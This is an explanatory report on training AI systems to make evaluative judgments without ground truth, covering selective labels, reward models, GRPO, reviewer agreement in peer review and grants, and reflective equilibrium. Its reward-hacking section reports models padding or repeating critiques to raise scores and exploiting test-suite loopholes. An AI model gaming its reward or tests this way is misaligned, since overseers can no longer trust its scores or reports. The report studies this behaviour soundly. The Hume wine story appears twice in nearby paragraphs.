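# Training AI judgment on tasks with no ground-truth score

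## What is a judgment with no ground-truth score, and how is an AI trained to make one?

An evaluative judgment is a decision about how good something is, or which of several things is better, when no agreed procedure fixes the answer. Employers, funders and editors make such judgments, and developers now train AI systems, mostly large language models, to make them too. A model's arithmetic can be marked against ground truth, meaning a correct answer that a third party can check, but nobody has such an answer for whether one job candidate deserved an interview more than another. Training therefore has to draw on how people judge.

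Three examples recur throughout this report. The first is the hiring shortlist. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how a Fortune 500 firm chose whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected roughly 95% of them on the résumé alone, according to MIT Sloan. The second is the grant panel, whose members rank proposals for research not yet done. The third is the editor's choice among submissions. Researchers at the University of Vermont and the University of Colorado analysed more than 110,000 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors rejected about 80% of the submissions to *Science* without outside review.

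### Four ways for an answer to be missing

The phrase "there is no right answer", which might seem to fit all three cases, covers four different situations that call for different remedies.

Some questions have answers that are too expensive to check routinely. A long enough study could find out whether a chemical causes cancer. A funder could pay a second laboratory to test whether a grant applicant's pilot result replicates, but for most applications it won't. In such cases, a developer can pay to check a random sample thoroughly and train the AI on that sample.

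Sometimes the outcome that could score a judgment is known only much later. An employer learns how well someone does a job only after months or years of watching. Citations also take time to accumulate. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed articles accepted by one medical journal and found that their citations peaked in the third year after publication. A developer can wait for such outcomes or train on old cohorts, but the resulting model will have learned what made a good hire or a good paper some years ago.

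Outcomes are harder to use when they are observed only for the people or papers that somebody selected. Li and colleagues could see whether an applicant would be hired only if the firm had interviewed that applicant, and they had performance ratings for only a small subset of those hired. Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. A court that detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that defendant would have returned. Verification bias is a closely related problem long known in medicine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong because doctors send only some patients for the definitive test.

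Editors are a little better off, because a rejected paper can be published elsewhere. Of the 331 manuscripts that the medical journal rejected, 243 eventually appeared in 84 other journals. The other 88 have no publication record that could be used to check the editors' decisions. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because a model trained on interviewed applicants learns only about the kind of applicant who gets interviews. Somebody has to select a few cases that current practice would reject. Li and colleagues built an algorithm that does this by favouring the applicants for whom its predictions are least certain.

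Finally, people may dispute what would count as a right answer. Hug and Ochsner (2021), in *Do peers share the same criteria for assessing grant applications?*, asked humanities scholars in Switzerland about 23 criteria for early-career grants, and 938 replied. Statistical clustering sorted them into five groups. One endorsed a core of ten criteria, including feasibility, rigour and the applicant's competence. Another endorsed those ten and eight more, including originality. Two reviewers, one from each of these groups, could read a proposal the same way and still score it differently. The survey measured which criteria scholars favour in general, and they may apply others to an actual proposal. Still, waiting longer or spending more would not reveal which group is correct. Hug and Ochsner add that a funder may even want reviewers with different criteria, such as applied and basic researchers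 on one panel.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to tell a dispute of this kind from the other three situations. They distinguish what decision-makers care about, such as job performance, from the proxy in the records, such as a manager's reviews. Nobody observes the former directly, so no held-out data can show how well the proxy measures it. Among other checks, they recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries would remain.

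To apply the test to the editor, suppose an oracle gives the future citation count of every manuscript today, including those the journal will reject. This removes the problems of cost, delay and selection. The editor must still decide whether the journal exists to publish what others will cite, and that decision is evaluative judgment in the strict sense. Most real decisions mix evaluative judgment with questions of fact, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. In the *Science* data, manuscripts whose corresponding authors came from the most prestigious institutions had an 11.6% acceptance rate, against 3.4% for the least prestigious, and the researchers could not say how much of the gap reflected better work and how much reflected editors' deference to status.

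In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions "conceptual" if they have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method, but argument can still make progress on them. They bet that people can grade arguments more reliably than conclusions. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite is nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian has confined the claim to finite cases, and both supporters and opponents of the theory can see that. The researchers concede that they cannot easily justify the bet in theory, but they note that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments, because few of the big debates have ever ended.

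### How a model learns from human judgment

Training starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the three standard stages that follow.

1. Supervised fine-tuning is training on worked examples. Developers show the model inputs together with outputs that people wrote or approved, and adjust it so that those outputs become more probable. For a grant panel the examples could be past applications with the reviews that experienced panellists wrote.

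2. Next the developers collect judgments. Raters look at two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better, a pairwise comparison, or they give scores. From these the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. The fitting pushes the number up for outputs that raters preferred, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference.

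3. The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model in training, now called the policy, produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In symbols, the policy maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here r(x, y) is the reward for output y to prompt x, the KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting.

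People cannot read all the many thousands of outputs a policy produces in training, so they judge a sample and the reward model predicts their verdicts on the rest. An AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs, can replace the reward model. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, an AI judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion of a rubric. The weighted mean of those scores makes up half of the reward, and the rest comes from format, citation quality and tool use.

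A reward model can rank applicants by itself, so it may be all that a shortlist requires. A policy becomes necessary when the system has to write something, such as a referee's report. One model can also fill both roles, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a reward model writes critiques before giving its verdict and is also trained as a policy, with rewards for critiques that resemble human ones.

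Many recent systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO doesn't need the separate value-estimating model that an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), requires.

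Only differences within the group count. *RePO* (2025) points out that if every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the optimisation signal fades. The division also removes the size of the gaps between scores, so 6, 6, 6 and 7 yield exactly the same advantages as 2, 2, 2 and 10. This does little harm when a 1 means right and a 0 means wrong, but when the scores come from an AI judge, an arbitrary one-point difference can push the policy as hard as an eight-point difference in quality.

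### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a reward model. A short program compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Open-ended work can't be scored this way because, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes, several quite different outputs may be good, and a single output may satisfy one part of a request while failing another.

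*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of rewards on a small open model. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser, and only the prompts and the reward varied. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised the score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on chat prompts scored by a reward model, which never saw a reference answer, raised it to 79.2%. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the run with checked answers won 64.2% of its comparisons with an older GPT-4 model, and the reward-model run won 79.4%. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts did no better than 65.0%. The prompts also mattered, because using the reward model to score the mathematics problems added only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, presumably because answers to such problems differ in little except correctness.

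So a checkable reward does not by itself teach a model what open-ended tasks demand. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 chat conversations did even worse, lowering the model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 12.6%, though a better set of conversations might have helped. Another language model picked the winners for all these open-ended scores, so the gains show only what an AI judge prefers. The gap remained after a correction for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%), so those two features don't fully explain it, but this doesn't establish that people would prefer the answers after thinking them over.

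Without a checker, developers have five main kinds of signal to train on:

- Comparisons record which of two items a rater preferred, and they are quick to collect but carry no reasons.
- Rationales are the reasons that raters give for their verdicts, and a model can learn to reproduce the reasons as well as the verdict.
- Rubrics list weighted criteria, so that an AI judge can score an item piece by piece.
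- Expert verdicts come from a few people with long training in the subject, who may spend a quarter of an hour on a single short item.
- Past decisions, such as interview invitations and acceptance letters, already exist in large numbers and contain whatever the deciders got wrong.

### Reward hacking

All five signals feed a score that stands in for quality. Under training pressure, a policy finds ways to raise the score given by a reward model or AI judge without raising the quality it is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that this happens because reward models rely on features that merely accompany quality in their training data. The KL term in the training objective partly serves to limit reward hacking.

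*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained a model to write critiques, at first rewarding it for recall, the share of a human critic's points that its own critique also contained. The model learned to list an enormous number of points, because a long enough list covers almost anything. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalises superfluous points. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward rose again while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the AI judge that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

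Models can also hack checkable rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts exploiting test suites as reward hacking, and cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This result covers only one model family under one protocol. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that R1-Zero's developers trained it on rule-based rewards and avoided a learned reward model because they found it open to hacking in large-scale training.

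The researchers with the critique-writing model could tell something was wrong because its scores on outside benchmarks fell. An editor who ranks submissions with a learned judge is less likely to notice a problem, because there is no second measure to check against unless people go back and read the papers.

### Research without answer keys

The problem also affects AI systems that do research. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) make this case about research that reduces the risks of AI itself. They argue that once models do this research as well as human experts, the models' output may far exceed what people produce unaided, so a great deal depends on how early models reach that point relative to dangerous capabilities. Current training relies on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and models are typically worse at tasks where neither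 experiment nor proof can verify the result. Much of the work on governing and aligning AI has no answer that anyone can verify in practice, so researchers have to rely on argument.

As evidence of the weakness, they cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. The best model also fell short on their own index, scoring 73.6 in August 2026 against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

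Some researchers are more pessimistic about research taste, which *TastyBench* defines as the intuitions and good judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes their argument that training on human preferences or AI judges will not suffice, because only time and real-world impact show whether a research idea was good. But for much of the work that Cooper and colleagues have in mind, that evidence may never arrive, in which case waiting for impact cannot replace training on somebody's judgment. Whether that training can succeed depends on how good the judgments are to begin with.

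## How far do human judges agree with one another?

Evaluative judgments can't be marked against an answer key, but two judges' verdicts on the same item can be compared. If two competent judges often disagree, a model trained on one judge's verdicts may learn more about that judge than about the items.

The percentage of items on which two judges agree is the obvious measure, but it can be high by chance when most verdicts are alike. Suppose two recruiters each read the same 100 résumés and pick five applicants to interview, and only one applicant appears on both lists. They disagree about eight applicants, so they agree about 92%. But two recruiters who each picked five at random would agree about 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.16,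 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For numerical scores, researchers usually report a reliability coefficient, most often the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items being scored. If grant scores have an ICC of 0.25, differences between proposals account for a quarter of the variation, and the rest depends on who read them and when.

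### Conference papers reviewed twice

The most direct evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. Of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, giving a kappa of about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

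By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many submissions, and its new chairs wanted to know whether decisions had become more arbitrary. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found no obvious change. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.35. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

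In some of these splits, a committee had marked its own decision as one that could go the other way. If those cases are not counted as disagreements, the rate falls to 16.0%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks and "spotlights", and only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. This may be partly because the choices also depended on how broad an audience a paper would interest. But the researchers also found that agreement fell when they simulated stricter cut-offs, which is directly relevant to a firm that rejects 95% of its applicants based on their résumés.

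### Journals and grants

Journal reviewers agree less, at least as measured by kappa. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. Where studies reported ICCs or correlations instead, the mean reliability was 0.34. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so these averages may be too high. For research ideas in management, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports kappas of only 0.03 to 0.05 on its human panels. One of those panels consisted of 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

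Kappa is a disputed measure of agreement because it runs low when most verdicts are the same, as they were for the two recruiters. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* compares kappa with an alternative statistic, using reviews from one German journal, and concludes that peer review is more reliable than its reputation suggests. However, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially only about acceptance, not about rejection.

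*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It found no agreement among reviewers in either their scores or their written critiques.

All 25 applications, however, had won funding, some only after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that leaving out weak proposals can greatly lower the estimate of reliability. Reliability is the variance between proposals divided by the total variance, and leaving out weak proposals reduces the variance between proposals without reducing the disagreement among reviewers. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, and that of three reviewers' average was 0.61. The estimate fell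 to zero once about the lowest-scoring third of applications had been dropped.

Grant reviewers can identify weak proposals, but they have trouble distinguishing among the good ones, and funders have to choose from those. Erosheva and her co-authors suggest that reviewers might do better at this if funders asked them to compare only the strongest proposals.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed the scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. Averaging three reviewers' scores gave a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers. All of the proposals were eventually funded, half of them after revision, so these figures probably understate agreement across a normal pool of applications.

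The newest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including reviews of unsuccessful applications. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, but they used 3 to 5 on average.

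Discussion brings reviewers into agreement with others on their panel, but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on mock NIH panels with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. A developer who trains on one panel's scores after discussion will see consistent data and have no way of knowing that another panel would have produced different scores.

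### Job interviews

Employers have long tried to make job interviews more reliable by structuring them, which means asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers on a fixed scale. In a 1995 meta-analysis of interview reliability, Conway, Jako and Goodman estimated the highest correlation possible between interview ratings and job performance, given how inconsistent the ratings are. It was 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones.

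How well interviews predict performance is a separate question. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. They concluded that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for selective labels, and their revised average validity estimates for most methods are 0.10 to 0.20 lower. Structured interviews were the best single predictor in the revised estimates. Critics reply that choosing not to correct is also subjective, and that it makes tests of general mental ability look worse than they are.

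### Noise, standards and values

When two reviewers give the same proposal a 3 and a 6, their disagreement can have different causes, and a developer should treat it according to the cause.

The disagreement may be random noise. A reviewer who was tired that afternoon might have given the proposal a 5 the next morning. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) calls this occasion noise. It carries no information about the proposal, and averaging more ratings reduces it.

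Reviewers also disagree because some mark harder than others, but this explains little of the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence divided each NeurIPS score into a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper, a constant offset for each reviewer, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so the offsets made up less than a tenth of the total variance. In Norway, removing differences in harshness entirely would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%, according to Hesselberg and colleagues. A developer can correct for harshness by subtracting the offsets or by asking for pairwise comparisons, in which a harsh rater is harsh on both items. These corrections are worth making, though they won't reduce disagreement much.

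Standards can also differ in ways that a constant offset doesn't capture. Pier told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A model can learn how each reviewer turns weaknesses into scores only if each review is labeled with its reviewer.

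The last possibility is that the reviewers value different things, like the Swiss humanities scholars who disagreed over whether originality should be a criterion. More expertise won't necessarily make them agree. In the Norwegian data, reviews by hand-picked specialists showed about 15% more disagreement than other reviews, although the researchers had predicted less. They suggest that specialists may notice more issues on which informed people can reasonably differ, though specialists may also have received the harder applications. A developer who averages verdicts based on different values gets a compromise that perhaps none of the reviewers would defend. The developer could instead choose whose values the model should follow, or train it to predict each group's verdict separately.

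The usual data can't show how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is values, because each reviewer scores each item only once and both end up in the same unexplained variation. Having some reviewers score the same items again a few weeks later would help separate them. Noise should change between the two scorings, whereas a difference in standards or values should mostly persist. This is inexpensive compared with training a model, and developers could do it before deciding whether to average the scores.

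### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all raters share, with variance S, and a part peculiar to the individual rating, with variance N. The reliability of a single rating is r = S / (S + N). If the individual parts are independent of one another, averaging k ratings leaves S alone and divides N by k. The reliability of the average is then S / (S + N/k), which rearranges to the Spearman-Brown formula:

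k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With the two averages from the journal meta-analysis as starting points, the formula gives:

| Raters per item | Starting from 0.17 | Starting from 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The 0.17 is a kappa, which is not strictly the reliability that the formula requires. Kappa measures agreement on categories such as accept and reject, and it depends on how common each category is, so the left-hand column is only a rough guide. Still, both columns suggest that enough independent raters can produce a dependable average even when any two of them agree poorly.

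An average of many raters' scores can be reliable and still be wrong, because it keeps everything the raters share, including their mistakes. Suppose that single-rater reliability is 0.17, and that half of the shared variance reflects quality while the other half reflects a preference for long texts that is unrelated to quality. One rater's scores then correlate with quality at 0.29. Averaging 20 raters raises the correlation to 0.63, but no number of raters can raise it above 0.71. The correlation with length rises by the same amount, because averaging removes the noise that weakened both correlations.

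Judges can agree because they use the same shortcut, whether or not it identifies good work. Cortes and Lawrence give the extreme example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references and so agree perfectly. Forscher and colleagues may have found a real case among NIH reviewers, who agreed more about the investigator than about any other criterion they scored. The researchers speculate that the reviewers were counting past grants and publications. Cortes and Lawrence add that if errors are inevitable, some variation between committees may be preferable, because it keeps one kind of paper from being rejected every time.

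### A model of the judge

Averaging requires several raters for every item, but psychologists found a way to remove noise from a single judge. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted their judgments from the test scores. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the patients' actual diagnoses, which he had not used in the fitting, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own judgments.

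*A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (Dawes, 1971) found the same with a university admissions committee. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students, while a linear model of the committee reached 0.25. This technique is called judgmental bootstrapping. It works because the model keeps the weights that the judge usually gives to each piece of information and applies them identically every time. The gains in these two studies are small, but they required no additional ratings or answer key.

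The formula also keeps any errors in the weights. If an admissions committee overrates applicants from famous colleges, its formula will overrate them every time, whereas the committee was inconsistent enough to occasionally admit someone else.

A language model trained on ratings works on the same principle, but it can fit far more complex patterns than a linear formula. Given enough examples, it can rate more consistently than the people whose ratings it learned from, because their random errors on new items are unpredictable. With too few examples, it may memorise those errors. Because it reads the whole text instead of a handful of test scores, it can also learn biases that Goldberg's formulas could not represent.

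### The noise ceiling

Noise in training ratings largely cancels out over thousands of examples, but noise in the ratings used to test the model limits the score it can get. Even if a model predicts the shared part of reviewers' scores perfectly, its correlation with a single review can be no higher than the square root of that review's reliability, which is 0.41 for a reliability of 0.17 and 0.58 for 0.34. Testing against the average of several reviewers raises this limit, to 0.67 for four reviewers with an individual reliability of 0.17.

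*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that correlations between grant reviewers often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, and argues that this low reliability limits how well any outside system can agree with them. The limit is higher than the correlations themselves, because noise in both reviewers' scores lowers their agreement, while a noiseless model's agreement with a reviewer is lowered only by that reviewer's noise. Such a model could reach a correlation between 0.45 and 0.63. A model that agrees with reviewers better than they agree with one another may therefore just be more consistent than they are, without having better judgment.

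The ceiling applies to a model that sees only the item. A model that also knows who the reviewer is can exceed it by learning that person's standards and preferences. This would help predict a particular editor's decisions, but the higher score wouldn't mean the model had become a better judge of manuscripts.

Plain accuracy can hide the limit that disagreement between human judges sets on a model's performance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees made the same decision on 77.0% of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would have matched a committee's decisions 77.3% of the time on average.

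## What does it mean to endorse a judgment on reflection?

A model can match people's recorded verdicts and still learn judgments that those people would take back. Suppose an editor sends a weak paper to reviewers because it comes from a famous university, then regrets it when a colleague points this out. Her records include the decision but don't show that she regretted it. A better target for developers is the judgments a person would endorse on reflection, meaning those they would still accept after more time, more information, the best counterarguments and a check for known biases. This idea is much older than AI, and philosophers have explored how it could work and where it fails.

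### Good critics and ideal conditions

David Hume thought some literary judgments were better than others, even if beauty is a feeling in the reader. He found it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) finds the standard in the joint verdict of good critics, who have strong sense and delicate taste, have practised on works of the same kind and compared many of them, and are free of prejudice. By delicacy Hume means the ability to notice small ingredients, which he illustrates with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from one cask, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

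In a story Hume tells, two men are mocked for tasting leather and iron in a wine, until the cask is emptied and a key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Editors and grant panels seldom get this kind of proof. Hume says the two men's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had found the key, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Some of his conditions for good judgment are easy to turn into instructions for raters. A critic should read an important work more than once, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" and showy writing may please at first and then lose its appeal. The critic should also set aside any friendship or enmity with the author.

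Hume thinks even good critics will sometimes disagree. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that any of these preferences is mistaken. So even ideal raters will have some disagreements that further reflection won't resolve.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted in 1999), the philosopher David Lewis defines a value, along similar lines, as something we would tend to value under ideal conditions. On this view, people can be wrong about what is good because their present attitudes may differ from those they would have under ideal conditions, but facts about value are still facts about human psychology. This suits judgments without an answer key because a rater can still be wrong. The definition doesn't itself settle which conditions are ideal or who "we" are, and Lewis raises both questions himself. He also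 admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different.

### How principles and verdicts correct each other

John Rawls proposed a procedure called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from their "considered judgments", the verdicts they give when they know enough, are not upset or frightened, and have nothing to gain from the result. Rawls also sets aside hesitant verdicts and, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the method, those that are unstable over time. The person then looks for general principles that would explain the remaining verdicts. If a principle and a verdict conflict, they may revise or drop either one.

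Suppose a developer wants to train a model on an editor's 200 decisions about whether to send manuscripts to outside reviewers.

1. She discards the decisions that she made in a hurry, about friends' papers or without confidence. This leaves 150.
2. She writes down the principle she thinks she follows: a paper goes to reviewers if its methods could support its claim and the claim would matter to the field.
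3. She checks the principle against the 150 decisions and finds that it fits 130. In 14 of the 20 exceptions she sent out a paper with thin methods, and all 14 papers came from famous universities.
4. She could simply add that famous universities deserve the benefit of the doubt, which would account for those 14 decisions. If she stopped there she would have reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which tidies up existing opinions and changes little.
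5. For a *wide* equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant facts. Perhaps well-funded laboratories take precautions that a manuscript doesn't show. On the other hand, authors at small colleges with equally thin methods never got the chance to convince a reviewer.
6. If she concludes that affiliation reveals little about care, she reverses the 14 decisions. If it does reveal something, she may keep it in the principle with a small weight.
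7. She tries the revised principle on new manuscripts. One passes, but she still thinks that reviewers couldn't assess it, because the authors withhold their data. She adds a condition about data, and continues until neither her principle nor her verdicts need to change.

Her evidence in the fifth step must not come from the decisions under examination. If her belief that famous laboratories are careful is based on how many of their papers she has accepted, it adds no support. Data on how often their papers are later corrected or fail to replicate would add support. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, called this the independence constraint.

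Under this procedure, the editor's habit of favouring famous affiliations counts as a rater quirk only if she would reject it on reflection. She can never finish this reflection, because the full method requires her to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that standard impossibly demanding, so any endorsement a developer obtains is provisional.

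### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this idea for AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes what a superintelligent system should aim at. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but doesn't help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to values, proposing that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

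Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, names three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. It also addresses disagreement among extrapolated wishes. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose, but not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. If two people want different drinks and only one drink is available, Arbital suggests finding an acceptable compromise or flipping a coin. A funder with money for only one of two proposals also has to choose, and the equivalent of the coin flip would be a lottery among proposals that reflection fails to rank.

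Arbital considers the whole scheme far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI, and it isn't a training method. Its most useful idea for training a judge is Yudkowsky's notion of distance. An extrapolation is short if the person would readily agree once somebody explained it, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the present person would find the result incomprehensible. The wincing editor is a short-distance case. A model's prediction of what she would think after twenty more years of reading manuscripts covers a longer distance, and nobody could check it. Yudkowsky warns people against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point of ready agreement, because our predictions are unreliable and we are too fond of interfering for other people's good. On this view, we should accept Fred's judgment if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

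### Objections to reflection as a standard

Reflection may only make a bad starting point more coherent. Kelly and McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), point out that someone could hold, as a considered judgment, that killing at random is morally required. An editor might just as sincerely believe that serious work happens only at famous universities. Defenders reply that people should reject implausible judgments during reflection, when all the arguments are available, because anyone who removes them beforehand must already assume the standards in dispute. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* takes this side and argues against preselecting judgments. T. M. Scanlon adds that we can accept that a person has reflected conscientiously without accepting that the resulting principles are justified. A developer who asks raters to reflect will therefore expose only the errors that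 the raters would disown.

Rawls's precaution of dropping hesitant judgments can even make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. If that person discards every hesitant judgment, they lose this one before they can find support for it. Similarly, a developer who deleted an editor's low-confidence ratings would lose her vague suspicion that she is unfair to small colleges. It would be safer to keep those ratings and record her confidence in each.

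The order of reflection matters too. Rawls accepted that the path a person takes may affect which principles they settle on. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of cases influenced even professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the influence. Defenders say that a person who knows about such effects can compensate for them, but if philosophers don't, raters may not either. A developer can at least present the same cases and arguments to different raters in random order, and treat any verdict that depends on the order as unsettled. Scanlon doesn't consider it a disaster if two conflicting results are equally well supported, since both may be reasonable. In that case, a model is more accurate if it reports a near tie than if it picks a winner.

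A persuader can also steer reflection by choosing which arguments a person hears. The risk increases if an AI supplies them, because its training may have rewarded it for winning agreement. Presenting both sides helps only if both are argued about equally well. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to explain the inconsistency and see what the person then asks for. If the answer varies wildly with the wording of the explanation, Arbital recommends falling back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose. Developers could apply the same check to raters by having several people independently write the same counterargument, then distrusting any change of mind that only one version produces.

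The hardest objection to answer is that somebody must decide whose reflection counts. Hume chose good critics, and Yudkowsky chose everyone now alive. Rawls at first described one person working out their own views, but later hoped that people with different moral outlooks would reach the same political principles for different reasons. Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their theory of disadvantage in response. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, recommends using the public's verdicts on particular cases, because philosophers' principles have already influenced their own verdicts. A medical funder might therefore ask patients which outcomes matter and scientists which projects are feasible. This division of labour is sensible, but the funder chose it before anyone reflected, and a different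 choice could produce a different model.

### Four tests of endorsement

The philosopher Peter Singer called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous" because its defenders treat every criticism of the method as one more thing to reflect on. Experiments can be more definite. A developer can improve a rater's conditions one at a time and see which verdicts change, though no developer can observe what the rater would think under ideal conditions.

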